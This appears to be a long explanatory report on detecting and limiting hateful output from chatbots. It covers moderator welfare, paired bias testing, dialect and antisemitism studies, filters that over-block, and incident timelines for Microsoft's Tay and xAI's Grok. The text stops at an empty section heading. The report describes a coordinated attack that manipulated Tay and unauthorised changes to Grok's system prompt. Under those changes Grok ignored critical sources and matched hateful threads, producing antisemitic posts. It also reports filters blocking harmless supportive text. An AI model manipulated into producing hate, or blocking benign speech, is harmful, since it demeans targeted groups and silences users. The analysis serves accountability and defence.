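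Reviewers sometimes need local knowledge as well as fluency in the language. Advice to "remember" a particular year could be a threat in a town where a massacre took place that year, but harmless in another town. A fluent reviewer from elsewhere might miss the threat.

Most of GlobalLogic's super raters were in the United States and moderated content in English. OpenAI bars contractors who check other people's ratings from using AI translation, according to Tech Times UK, so it presumably needs native or fluent speakers of each language. Such speakers matter most for languages such as Arabic and Turkish, where classifiers are weak.

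In December 2024, Google told contractors to stop skipping prompts outside their expertise. They had to rate what they understood and add a note about the rest. The notes can work for a question about chemotherapy, because raters know whether they have medical training. They are much less useful for a coded insult, because a rater who doesn't recognise the code has no reason to write one.

### Harm to reviewers

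Park and colleagues review research that has found distress, burnout, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder among moderators of users' posts. Attacks on a moderator's own group can be especially painful. Repeated exposure may also change what moderators believe. After reading comments attacking some baseball players, one participant in the HateBuffer study began to wonder whether the players had really done something wrong.

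The evidence on people who review AI output comes mainly from individual accounts. Sawyer said that pressure at work caused her anxiety and panic attacks, and that her employer provided no mental health support. Nobody had warned her about the content or asked her to sign a consent form. GlobalLogic declined to comment. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, includes complaints about time pressure, poor training and a lack of mental health protection.

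xAI did warn its staff. In spring 2025 it asked members of its human data team to sign a waiver stating that the material could be "disturbing, traumatising, and/or cause you psychological stress". A warning lets people turn down the work if they can afford to, but it does nothing for those who stay.

How much hate a reviewer sees depends on the queue. Someone who rates randomly chosen chatbot answers will rarely see any. In the earlier example, about 30% of the answers that both checks flag are hateful, so a person who reads only those could find the work much more distressing.

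Employers have tried remedies with mixed results. Park and colleagues cite a study in which pleasant videos during breaks improved the mood of people labelling footage of car accidents. Another study found no benefit from cute or relaxing pictures during breaks from sexist, racist and threatening text. Blurring images or removing their colour has helped moderators without making them less accurate. Text is harder to treat this way because the harm comes from its meaning, which the reviewer has to understand to make a decision.

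### HateBuffer: softening the text

HateBuffer hides the target of a comment behind a grey box and replaces offensive expressions with milder ones written by a language model. The moderator can click to see the original words. In one example, HateBuffer changed a comment blaming women for Korea's "downfall" to one blaming a hidden group for an "embarrassing moment".

Park and colleagues divided 80 people into four groups of 20 and asked each person to moderate 100 user-written Korean news comments, half of them hateful. The control group saw the original comments. One group saw comments with the targets hidden, and another saw softened wording. The fourth saw both changes and could reveal the originals. Participants rated their mood and fatigue before and after the task.

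| | Original text | Target hidden | Wording softened | Both, with originals available |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mood before | 12.00 | 10.65 | 10.35 | 10.35 |
| Mood after | 1.95 | 2.70 | 0.20 | −0.30 |
| Fatigue before | 2.60 | 2.25 | 2.80 | 3.75 |
| Fatigue after | 9.05 | 6.20 | 8.35 | 10.50 |
| Rated severity of hateful comments (1 to 5) | 3.94 | 3.56 | 3.66 | 3.58 |
| Accuracy | 79% | 75% | 80% | 79% |
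| Recall | 62% | 54% | 67% | 71% |
| Minutes taken | 18.1 | 18.1 | 26.1 | 25.2 |

Mood is scored from −24 (worst) to 24 (best), and higher fatigue scores mean more fatigue. All four groups felt considerably worse after about 20 minutes of work. The differences between groups in final mood, fatigue, accuracy and recall could be due to chance, even though the 71% looks impressive. However, the tool made hateful comments seem less severe, and softened wording significantly slowed the work.

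Participants liked the tool more than these results suggest. Among those who saw only softened wording, 75% agreed that it protected their mental wellbeing. Among those who could reveal the original wording, some said the extra click gave them time to prepare, but 55% disagreed that seeing the originals on request protected them.

The extra time may have cancelled out the benefit of milder words. Participants also had to guess what the original said, which is tiring and can bring the insult to mind anyway. The experiment was too short to detect effects that build up over months, and with groups of 20, it could detect only large differences. Only 11 of the 80 participants had moderated an online community, and most were in their twenties.

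A company could reasonably offer HateBuffer as an option, but the results don't justify imposing it. If it slowed reviewers of chatbot answers as much as it slowed these participants, a team that reads 300 answers a day would read only about 215, and the 286 daily flags in the earlier example would create a growing backlog. Introducing the tool without lowering the hourly target could easily make the job more stressful. Park and colleagues also mention a standard recommendation of a 7.5-minute break after every 50 minutes of reviewing, which is at least easy to adopt.

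### What users report and what they miss

User reports are valuable because they concern answers that the filters let through. In the running example, 14 hateful answers a day get past both checks. If one in ten of the people who receive them complained, and users wrongly reported one harmless answer in 100,000, the company would get one or two correct reports a day and about 100 mistaken ones. Only about 1.4% of the reports would be correct, but this is still about 10,000 times the share of hateful answers in a random sample of the answers users received.

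The other 12 or 13 hateful answers would go unreported. Some users asked for them, and others may agree with them. A pupil may not recognise an old antisemitic trope, or may believe a calm denial of the Holocaust. The people an answer demeans are usually not in the chat and never find out. Users also cannot see when a chatbot treats someone else better, as in the earlier letting example.

A rise in reports can be misleading too, since it may come from a news story or an organised campaign. Park and colleagues cite figures from 2024 in which X users made 66.9 million reports of hate speech and X removed just over 2 million hateful posts. The figures show how much sorting a company may have to do. They do not mean that 97% of the reports were wrong, because many people can report the same post and X may fail to remove hateful ones. The figures also cover users' posts, and private chats should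 attract far fewer reports.

A correct report helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it. In June 2025, X users complained that Grok was altering photos of real women to undress them, and one such post got more than 27 million views. Those complaints were about images, but a report about hateful text would have met the same obstacle if X's safety staff did not know whom to call at xAI.

### Outside groups

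Outside groups can look for problems that ordinary users don't notice. *AI-Generated Antisemitism*, by CyberWell, which tracks antisemitism online, describes 307 AI-generated antisemitic items that people posted on social media between January 2025 and February 2026. CyberWell had checked each item, and together they had more than 30 million views. Nearly 80% of the items appeared on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, so the findings mostly concern video and images, and only indirectly chatbot text.

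The platforms removed 63.5% of the items, from 88.2% on TikTok to 20% on X. Posts that glorified or incited violence often had hundreds of thousands of views before the platforms removed them. The posts that stayed up were usually less explicit and relied on coded language, mockery or labels such as "#satire". CyberWell's staff could recognise these posts as antisemitic because they specialise in the subject. The group did not draw a random sample, so its data cannot show how common such material is. Removing a post does not change the AI system that produced it.

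Testers can question a chatbot directly, as the Anti-Defamation League did in English and Persian. They can ask the same question about different groups and compare the answers, which a user with one reply cannot do. But they cannot see the company's records, so they don't know how often real users receive bad answers or whether a filter blocked other bad answers. A tester who sends hundreds of hateful prompts may also look like the abusive customers that Microsoft's monitoring is designed to catch, and could lose access before finishing the test.

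## Finding bias that no single answer reveals

A company that checks answers one at a time would probably never notice the bias in the letting agent's chatbot described earlier. A reviewer reading its curt reply to the applicant with a Nigerian surname finds no broken rule, and a classifier scores the reply near zero.

Comparing replies from live traffic is not enough to show bias. Real applicants differ in income, references and writing style, and these differences could explain a gap between two groups. To rule that out, a tester has to send prompts that differ in only one respect.

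### How a paired test works

A tester writes an ordinary enquiry about a flat, copies it and changes only the surname. She sends the two versions in separate chats, so that neither affects the other, and repeats this with hundreds of enquiries. She uses many surnames, because a single one might also suggest a person's age or class. Someone who cannot see the names then checks every reply for the same thing, such as whether the chatbot offered a viewing.

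Suppose 500 pairs produce these invented results:

| | Nigerian surname: offer | Nigerian surname: no offer | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| English surname: offer | 370 | 60 | 430 |
| English surname: no offer | 25 | 45 | 70 |
| Total | 395 | 105 | 500 |

The chatbot offered a viewing to 86% of the applicants with English surnames and 79% of those with Nigerian surnames, a difference of 7 percentage points. Only the 85 pairs with different outcomes contribute to that difference. If *b* is the number of pairs in which only the English surname got an offer, *c* the number in which only the Nigerian surname did, and *n* the number of pairs, then

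difference = (*b* − *c*)/*n*

standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*.

The standard error here is about 1.8 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3.4 to 10.6 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. With only 50 pairs and the same proportions, the interval would run from about −4 to 18 points, and the tester could not tell whether the chatbot was biased.

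Chatbots can answer the same prompt differently on different occasions, which may explain the 25 pairs in which only the Nigerian surname got an offer. The tester can measure this variation by sending each enquiry twice. Testing many groups can also produce false alarms. If she made 20 comparisons at the usual 5% standard, she would expect about one false alarm even from a chatbot that treated everyone equally, so she should repeat any surprising result with new prompts.

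A gap of 7 points is easy to overlook, but if 1,000 people with Nigerian surnames wrote to the agent, about 70 of them would miss a viewing that they would have been offered under an English name.

### When only the dialect differs

Users rarely state their race in a prompt, but the way they write may suggest it. Sociolinguists have long used the matched guise technique, in which listeners judge speakers from recordings in different dialects. Hofmann and colleagues adapted it for language models in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024). They gave models texts in African American English, a dialect spoken by many Black Americans, and in Standard American English, then asked the models about each text's writer.

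The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. When asked to sentence imaginary murderers, they chose the death penalty significantly more often if the defendant's statement was in that dialect. The prompts did not mention race. Making the models larger did not help, and training with human feedback widened the gap between what they expressed openly and what they implied. When the prompt did mention race, the newer models of the time, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, were positive about African Americans, so a company that tested only such prompts would have concluded that the problem was solved.

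Newer models have the same problem. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with versions in Standard American English that had the same meaning. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model to rate both versions from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, including intelligence, politeness and aggression. The models rated the African American English versions lower on intelligence and politeness and higher on aggression.

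The bias was larger when a model was given both versions side by side than when it rated them separately. Any system that ranks people, such as one that compares job applications, could therefore look fairer than it is if tested on one person at a time. The pattern may not hold for all models, since it did not appear consistently in other versions of Llama.

Naming the dialect in the prompt made the bias even worse. Developers may have trained their models to be careful about mentions of race but not about names of dialects, which could explain why this result seems to contradict the earlier finding about open mentions of race. Kondapally and colleagues also retrained Llama to give both versions of a tweet the same score. This reduced the gap on several traits when the model rated tweets separately, but the improvement did not reliably carry over to side-by-side comparisons.

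A test can also miss bias by measuring the wrong outcome. For *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) collected about 26,600 one-sentence answers from two downloadable models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B. In some prompts, the user claimed to be a Black, White or Singaporean man. In others, the user stated no identity but wrote the instruction in African American English, Singaporean English or Standard American English.

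Users who said they were Black got more refusals. Users who wrote in either non-standard dialect got almost none, and their answers were slightly closer to the Wikipedia text the researchers used as a reference. But those answers were also more negative, especially about politics and religion. The dialect instructions were artificial and more casual ("Yo, I'ma need some help") than the standard one, so informality may explain part of the effect. A company would need to test stated identity and dialect separately, and measure the tone of answers as well as the number of refusals.

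### Stereotypes about Jewish people

One story about a Jewish financial analyst is unobjectionable, but a chatbot that keeps giving Jewish characters such jobs is repeating a stereotype. Gal Gutman and Michael Gilead, whose findings appear in the first section, looked for such patterns in GPT-4 Turbo's writing (*From Myth to Model*, *American Psychologist*, mid-2026). They had the model produce 126 Jewish and 126 non-Jewish American names and write a biography of about 100 words for each. They then removed the names and all references to religion, and asked for ratings of each character's personality and social position.

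GPT-4 Turbo itself, DeepSeek and 378 people rated the characters, according to The Times of Israel's *AI models are absorbing antisemitism from humans, study says*. They saw the characters with Jewish names as more competent, privileged, dominant and obsessive, and less likeable. Tel Aviv University's *What's in a Name?* (2026) gives two examples. Zachary Oppenheimer, 52, is an ambitious financial analyst who struggles with the personal toll of success. Curtis Stewart, also 52, is stubborn and cynical but brings history to life and supports the people around him.

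Human readers who did not know the names also saw the difference, so it must be in the biographies. If it had appeared only in language models' ratings, it might have come from the way the models rate people.

The evidence that this would affect ordinary users is weaker. The Jerusalem Post reports that the prompt told the model to imagine itself as a novelist skilled at choosing names that suit a character's traits, which practically invites stereotypes. The researchers later asked models which fictional characters fitted the "Jewish" profile, and the answers included Sherlock Holmes, Walter White and Michael Corleone. They then said they were researching prejudice and asked several models which social groups people associate with such characters' traits. All the models named Jews, but a model could identify an antisemitic stereotype without applying it, and the study did not test whether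 the models treated Jewish users or job applicants worse.

### Patterns across thousands of stories

*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study that used newer models and a more neutral task. It asked 23 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to write short stories in ten languages. Each prompt gave one fact about the main character, such as religion or income, and a situation, such as a job interview. With 79 facts and 36 situations, each model wrote 2,844 stories per language, which made about 650,000 stories across all models and languages. Three language models then extracted the character's other attributes, such as profession and education.

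To find stereotypes, the researchers calculated what statisticians call lift:

lift = *P*(*b* given *a*)/*P*(*b*).

For example, if 5% of all characters work in finance but 12% of Jewish characters do, the lift is 2.4. The researchers kept associations that had a lift of at least 2 and were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. This left 1,580 associations, many of them harmless, such as older characters being retired. A panel of 247 people in the UK judged which associations reinforced harmful stereotypes.

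Every model produced between 20 and 45 harmful associations. In 12 of the 23 models, Jewish characters were disproportionately likely to work in finance, and in 10, rich characters were disproportionately likely to be Jewish. All 23 linked non-binary characters with the arts. Yet the best models score almost perfectly on older multiple-choice tests of bias, so a model can evidently recognise a stereotype in a test question and still use it in a story.

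English-only testing would have missed much of this, since about half of a model's harmful associations appeared in no more than two of the ten languages. The panel members who judged the associations all lived in one country and may have overlooked stereotypes that readers elsewhere would recognise. When asked to rate the associations, the models broadly agreed with the panel but underestimated the harm of stereotypes about religion, age and immigration. A company that relied on a model to sort the results might therefore dismiss the link between Jewish characters and finance.

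Deployers can reduce these patterns without retraining a model. The models produced fewer harmful associations when the prompt forbade stereotypical portrayals, but asking for diverse and inclusive characters made little difference.

### The same questions in Persian and English

In March 2026, during the war between the United States, Israel and Iran, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL) compared how GPT-5, Gemini 3 Fast, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1 answered the same questions in different languages. It published the results that July in *Lost in Translation*. The researchers asked each model every question ten times in each language. They wrote the questions to sound like those of a user who had come across conspiracy theories, such as whether Donald Trump was acting as a puppet for the Jews. ADL reports eight questions and 800 answers, but eight questions would produce only 640. The report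 also refers to a "Prompt 10", so there were probably ten questions.

Gemini 3.1 Pro translated the Persian answers and GPT-4.1 summarised the main points of each set. ADL's researchers then read all the answers and compared their themes, rather than giving numerical scores. A native speaker reviewed 20 randomly chosen answers and some of the important examples.

The researchers judged all four models worse in Persian. When asked whether US behaviour towards Iran had been "Jewlike", Gemini identified the word as an antisemitic trope in English, but in Persian it usually discussed strategy and national interests. Grok firmly rejected the puppet theory in English, but one of its Persian answers said only that Trump was not a puppet "in the strictest sense". ChatGPT's English answers contained nearly 300 links to sources, and its Persian answers had none. Some Persian answers treated the war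 as hypothetical, although it had already begun.

ADL distinguishes gaps in knowledge from gaps in interpretation. An answer that overlooks a war shows a gap in knowledge and is wrong in any language. The "Jewlike" case is more complicated because the Persian word, though derogatory, is a common adjective. ADL suggests that models learn from Persian texts that use the word without comment, while English texts more often explain why such language is antisemitic.

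### What a campaign group's test can establish

ADL's results are useful even though it campaigns against antisemitism and chose questions likely to expose it. Such a test can show that a failure exists, and ADL published its questions and named the models, so a company can try to reproduce the failure. Some findings, such as the missing links, do not depend on ADL's definition of antisemitism.

The test used leading questions about Jewish puppets, which most ordinary Persian speakers do not ask, so it cannot show how often they receive such answers. It also cannot measure the size of the gap, because the readers had no fixed scale and the report does not describe any attempt to hide from them which language an answer came from. They read most of the Persian answers only in machine translation, which could have softened or sharpened the wording. The 800 answers came from only ten questions,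 so they reveal much less about a model than answers to 800 different questions would.

A company could turn the comparison into a paired test by having Persian and English speakers record whether each answer identified the slur. Ten answers per language might be enough to detect a large gap. If all ten English answers identified the slur and only one Persian answer did, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. If seven Persian answers did, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in five. ADL's *AI Chatbots Consistently Fail to Identify and Reject Antisemitism in Persian* (2026) calls on companies to audit all the languages they support. Such audits would be a better use of its findings than arguing over which chatbot did worst.

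### When the filter is biased

The software that screens answers can also treat groups unequally. One of the most detailed audits of a working filter tested AutoMod, which moderates users' comments on the live-streaming platform Twitch. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) set up private streams and sent more than 107,000 comments from four research datasets through AutoMod, mostly at its strictest setting.

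AutoMod stopped 22% of the hateful comments and 16% of the harmless ones. One dataset consisted of comments designed to fool such filters, which made the results worse. On two datasets of hate that mostly avoided slurs, AutoMod caught 6% and 7%. When the researchers took 110 hateful comments it had missed and replaced the names of groups with slurs, it caught all of them.

Twitch's rules allow sensitive words in an empowering context when the intent is clear. To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o write harmless educational and supportive sentences using sensitive terms from a list of 20. Twitch's AutoMod blocked 98.5% of these sentences at its strictest setting and 89.5% at a milder setting. It blocked the comment "All LGBTQ people should live freely" but allowed a comment saying that trans students should have separate classes so they don't "gross me out".

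A filter like this can silence the people it is meant to protect, because they have more reason than others to use the words it blocks. Gay people talk about being gay, and victims of racism may need to quote what someone called them. In a chatbot, the filter may block both the user's question and the answer. A teenager who asks how to tell his parents that he is gay might get an error message, while someone who asks for a polite argument against gay teachers gets a full reply. Shukla and colleagues cite a separate 2025 study of commercial moderation tools, including OpenAI's, that found similar problems.

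A filter's overall error rate can hide bias against one group. Suppose a chatbot gives 10 million answers a day, and 100,000 of them are harmless answers about gay people. If the filter wrongly blocks 2% of these and 0.1% of all other answers, the overall rate of wrong blocks is about 0.12%. But answers about gay people account for about 17% of the wrong blocks and only 1% of the traffic. A company can find the problem with a paired test, which changes only the group mentioned in harmless answers and compares how often the filter blocks each version.

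Filters can also affect what future models learn. Haq and Saldías cite research showing that the filters developers use to clean training data disproportionately remove African American English. The dialect made up 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major datasets. Models trained on so little of it often misjudge the sentiment of what its speakers write. If developers then use those models as moderators, the next filter may misjudge the dialect even more often.

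### Texts that mix two languages

Many bilingual people switch languages mid-sentence, and chatbots often reply in the same style. Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026), in *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, tested how such mixing affects a filter. They used software to rewrite texts that language models had written for HateBench, making a mixed Tamil-English version and a Tamil version of each. After removing poor rewrites, they had 3,017 texts in all three forms.

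Their filter was a small multilingual classifier trained on English examples. It allowed texts that scored below 0.031, flagged those above 0.80 and sent the rest to a person. The researchers chose these thresholds using English texts and left them unchanged.

| | English | Tamil-English | Tamil |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hateful texts allowed | 4.0% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Harmless texts flagged | 6.9% | 10.4% | 6.0% |
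| All texts sent to a person | 13.8% | 29.7% | 63.7% |
| Decisions that differed from the English version | – | 27% | 56% |

The filter was less certain about mixed-language texts than about English ones, so it sent more than twice as many to reviewers and flagged more harmless ones. One text it flagged only in the mixed version said there was nothing bad about being a Muslim. Because the filter also missed less hate in mixed language, a company that tracked only missed hate would think it worked better there. The extra work would fall on the few reviewers who can read both languages, and users who mix languages would wait longer for a decision.

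The researchers ran the filter on both the English and the mixed version of each text, and sent the text to a person whenever the two decisions differed. Only 0.3% of hateful texts then got through, and wrong flags fell to 4.6%, but reviewers had to read 35.5% of all texts. A real company would usually have only one version and would need to translate it to get the other.

The exact figures apply only to one small classifier tested on artificial rewrites in one pair of languages. A leading language model would probably do better. But another classifier did much worse, with its rate of wrong flags rising from 2.9% in English to 43.6% in mixed text. A company that offers a chatbot in several languages therefore cannot assume that thresholds set in English will work in the others.

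### Whose label counts

All these error rates depend on someone's decision about which texts are hateful. In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) investigated whether that decision depends on who makes it. They took 2,520 short texts about eight groups, including Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQ+ people. They call the texts posts, but a language model wrote them, so they are closer to chatbot output than most moderation data. They also placed many of the texts in invented conversations, which brought the total to 6,822. Three members of the group concerned and three outsiders rated each one for toxicity.

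Insiders and outsiders reached different verdicts on 27.5% of the texts. Outsiders were usually stricter, particularly on texts about women, Jewish people and LGBTQ+ people. But on texts about Asian people, outsiders more often missed harm that insiders saw. Hiring cautious outsiders would therefore produce too many flags for some groups and too few for others, by the insiders' standards.

The researchers treated the insiders' verdicts as correct and tested existing tools on 669 of the texts. OpenAI's moderation tool agreed with the insiders 63.6% of the time, and Perspective 58.6%. About 60% of the dataset was harmless, so a tool that never flagged anything would have scored about as well. OpenAI's tool was right about 73.8% of the texts concerning women but only 53.5% of those concerning Black people. (The second figure rests on roughly 70 texts, so it could be off by more than ten points.)

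The two groups of raters disagreed on 27.5% of the texts, so a tool that matched the outsiders' ratings perfectly would agree with the insiders only about 72.5% of the time. A score near 70% could therefore mean that a tool detects poorly, or that it detects well by the outsiders' standards.

Suvarna and colleagues recommend insiders' labels as the standard. A classifier they trained on those labels scored 75.2%, compared with 72.3% for one trained on outsiders' labels and 74.9% for one trained on both. The advantage over combined labels amounts to two texts out of 669, so it could easily be due to chance. The better argument for insiders is that they know more about what an insult means to the people it targets. But they also disagree with one another. Their agreement ranged from 0.30 to 0.47, depending on the group concerned, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect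 agreement.

### How disagreement limits accuracy

When readers disagree with each other, even an ideal classifier cannot match all their labels. Suppose all qualified readers agree on 70 of 100 texts and split two to one on the other 30. A classifier does best by always predicting the majority label. If it is tested against the labels of one randomly chosen reader, it will match all 70 of the clear texts and, on average, 20 of the 30 disputed ones, for a score of 90%.

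Using the majority verdict of three random readers raises this ceiling only to about 92%, because two or more of the three will hold the minority view on about a quarter of the disputed texts. A larger panel would raise it further but would hide a lasting disagreement between groups. If a quarter of the readers belong to the group a text is about, and they all object to it while everyone else accepts it, a large panel will almost always label it harmless. The classifier can then get a perfect score while missing texts that only this group objects to.

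A company can avoid this by keeping the individual labels and calculating separate scores against insiders' and outsiders' verdicts. When the two scores differ, someone has to decide whose standard the product should follow, and more training data will not settle that. The same problem affects the hidden tests companies use to check reviewers. If the "correct" answer is the majority view, a Black reviewer who correctly recognises a friendly use of a reclaimed slur could be marked wrong. Hidden tests should therefore use texts on which insiders and outsiders agree, and the company should learn from the disputed ones instead of marking reviewers down for them.

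## How hateful output was detected and stopped: Tay and Grok

Readers may disagree about whether a reclaimed slur is hateful, but hardly anyone would defend a chatbot that praises Hitler. When output is that bad, the company's speed in stopping it matters most. Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016 and xAI's Grok in 2025 both posted publicly on Twitter (now X), so outsiders could see roughly when each failure began and ended, which they can't do when failures happen in private chats.

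### From the first bad post to the public explanation

A company first detects the problem through an alert, a reviewer or a complaint. Someone then confirms that the post is genuine, since people fake screenshots, and looks for others like it. To contain the problem, the company can delete the posts, restore the previous version of the system or stop the bot from replying. It then finds the cause, fixes it, tests the fix and discloses what happened.

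Containment should come before the search for a cause because the bot keeps posting in the meantime. If a fault produces *r* hateful replies an hour, the total number is

*r* × (time to detect + time to confirm + time to contain).

If a faulty update makes 1% of replies hateful on a public bot that writes 100,000 replies a day, the bot posts about 42 hateful replies an hour. If staff take eight hours to notice, half an hour to confirm the problem and half an hour to switch off the bot, it posts about 375. If they also spend three hours looking for the cause before they switch it off, the total rises to 500.

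Most of the delay in this example comes before anyone notices the problem, and an automatic alert could remove nearly all of it. At the rates assumed in earlier sections, two checks in a row would normally flag about three of this bot's replies a day, but about 36 an hour after the faulty update. An alert set at five flags in an hour would then go off in about eight minutes, and it would almost never go off by chance.

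Deleting the posts can destroy evidence, so staff should first save each post along with the thread it answered, the system prompt and the model version. They can then test the fix by rerunning each prompt several times. For a prompt that used to produce a hateful reply 30% of the time, ten acceptable replies in a row would occur only about 3% of the time if nothing had changed.

### Tay: a day on Twitter

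Microsoft launched Tay in March 2016 as a chatbot to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. Its Chinese chatbot XiaoIce had about 40 million users, and Microsoft wanted to see whether a similar bot would succeed in a different culture. According to Microsoft's *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), the developers had built filters, run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested the bot, but a group of users mounted a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability, and Tay began posting offensive tweets. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* describes racist, sexist and xenophobic slurs, and reports that Microsoft took Tay down within 24 hours of its launch.

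Microsoft apologised two days after launching Tay and took full responsibility for failing to foresee the attack. It promised to bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious users. Microsoft did not explain in the apology what the vulnerability was or who first noticed the tweets, so other developers could learn little from it about how to prevent or detect a similar attack.

Microsoft also argued that developers cannot predict every misuse without learning from mistakes, often in public. That is probably true, but it better supports watching a new bot closely on its first day than releasing it to all of Twitter at once.

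### May 2025: an unauthorised instruction

In February 2025, before Grok posted about "white genocide", users discovered that its system prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to Czopek, the xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin blamed a former OpenAI employee who he said had not yet fully absorbed xAI's culture. Babuschkin also said that the change conflicted with the company's values and that xAI had reversed it as soon as users pointed it out. The instruction was not hateful, but the incident showed that an employee could change how a public bot behaved and that the company might learn of it from users.

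According to xAI, someone made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14 that directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes one such reply to a baseball podcast that had asked for a player's statistics. The problem was obvious to anyone who received such an answer, so users may well have noticed it before xAI did.

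The replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before explaining the cause late on May 15.

A bad instruction is a plausible cause, since it would explain why Grok suddenly raised the same subject in answers about baseball and taxes, and why the problem ended so quickly. But calling the change "unauthorised" does not explain who made it, why, or how they got past any review. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI did not say what had happened to the staff involved. Czopek points out that Musk was promoting the unfounded claim of a white genocide at about the same time. That does not prove he had anything to do with the change, but it made a fuller explanation more important.

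The explanation is less convincing for the doubts Grok posted the same week about the Holocaust death toll. Grok later attributed them to a "programming error" and the unauthorised change, according to Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025), in *Elon Musk's Grok goes viral for reviving a long-debunked claim about Auschwitz*. xAI had described the change as an instruction about one political topic, and it is not obvious why that would affect an answer about another.

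xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to prevent employees from changing them without review. It also promised to monitor Grok 24 hours a day to catch anomalies early, as Gonzales reported for the technology site eWeek.

Over the July 4 weekend, xAI added an instruction that Grok should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Because Grok's prompts were public, The Verge was able to report the change on July 7, the day before Grok's posts about Hitler caused an outcry.

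### July 2025: 16 hours

The times below come from Engadget and Czopek and have been converted to Pacific time. The shutdown time is calculated from xAI's statement that the faulty update was live for 16 hours.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| July 4 | Musk announces that xAI has "significantly" improved Grok |
| July 7, about 11 p.m. | The faulty update goes live |
| July 8, morning | xAI notices bad replies and starts investigating |
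| July 8, about 3 p.m. | xAI disables the bot on X; a post from Grok calls its earlier posts an "unacceptable error" |
| July 8, about 4 p.m. | Another post says that xAI is removing the posts and has acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts |
| July 9 | xAI releases Grok 4 |
| July 11, late evening | xAI apologises and explains the cause |

Some of the worst posts came after a troll account named Cindy Steinberg celebrated the deaths of children in a Texas flood. Grok treated the surname as evidence of a pattern among Jews, then recommended Hitler as the person to deal with it. *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025), written by members of Congress, says that Grok repeated a neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour. Even a simple count of repeated phrases should have detected that.

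It is unclear who first noticed the bad replies. xAI said it observed them that morning, but the post about banning hate speech said the company had acted "since being made aware of the content". An Associated Press report in Newsday says xAI took down posts after complaints. Both accounts could be true if complaints prompted staff to investigate.

The timings suggest xAI was slow to contain the fault. If "morning" meant Pacific time, at least three hours passed between the first sighting and the shutdown. Switching off replies sooner would have inconvenienced people who wanted Grok to check a fact, but it would have stopped the antisemitic posts while engineers looked for the cause.

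xAI found the cause of Grok's hateful posts through ablations, experiments that remove part of a system and check whether its behaviour changes. It said an update had accidentally restored old instructions, and identified three groups of lines as responsible. The first described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second was an instruction to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and the third was to write engaging, humanlike replies that did not repeat the original post. Together they could lead Grok to put an engaging reply ahead of its usual values, and to match the hatred in a thread instead of refusing to join in.

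This explanation was much more useful than the one in May because it included the approximate start time, the duration and the wording of the faulty instructions. With these details, another developer could test whether similar instructions affected its own bot.

### Was the July update the whole cause?

Ablations can show that the instructions were necessary for the failure, but not that they were the only cause. Another model given the same instructions might have refused to praise Hitler.

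Musk's comments point to more than one cause. On July 9 he wrote that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts", though Engadget reports that some replies contained Nazi references without any such prompting. On July 12 he said he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but complained of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (Maginative, 2025). In the same post, he said the next foundation model should be much better. xAI's official explanation had not blamed the foundation model, which is the trained model that receives the system prompt's instructions.

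Experts told Czopek that Grok's training on X posts probably contributed to its hateful output. In June, Musk had asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" to use in training. The replies included false claims that second-hand smoke is not real and that COVID-19 vaccines caused millions of deaths. It is not known whether xAI trained Grok on those replies, and asking Grok would not settle the question.

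The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* calls xAI's explanation a flimsy excuse and blames Musk's efforts to build his own politics into the model. That goes further than the evidence, but its account of the repair raises doubts about the fix. xAI removed the old instructions, reorganised the system and told Grok not to engage directly with users who seemed to be manipulating it. The new prompt still encouraged politically incorrect claims if Grok had strong empirical evidence for them. A model that misjudges the evidence for an antisemitic claim could therefore post the claim while following the instruction.

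The faulty update probably explains why the outburst began when it did, and the model's training may explain why the update had such severe effects. xAI had also changed the published prompt a few days earlier, which made the causes harder to separate. Releasing one change at a time, to a small share of users, would have made the investigation easier.

In a lawsuit against xAI, former company engineer Devin Kim claims to have worked on reassessing Grok's political bias and discriminatory tendencies after the July incident (Сизов, 2026, *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok*). If so, xAI did not consider the new prompt a complete fix.

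### November 2025: one calm answer in French

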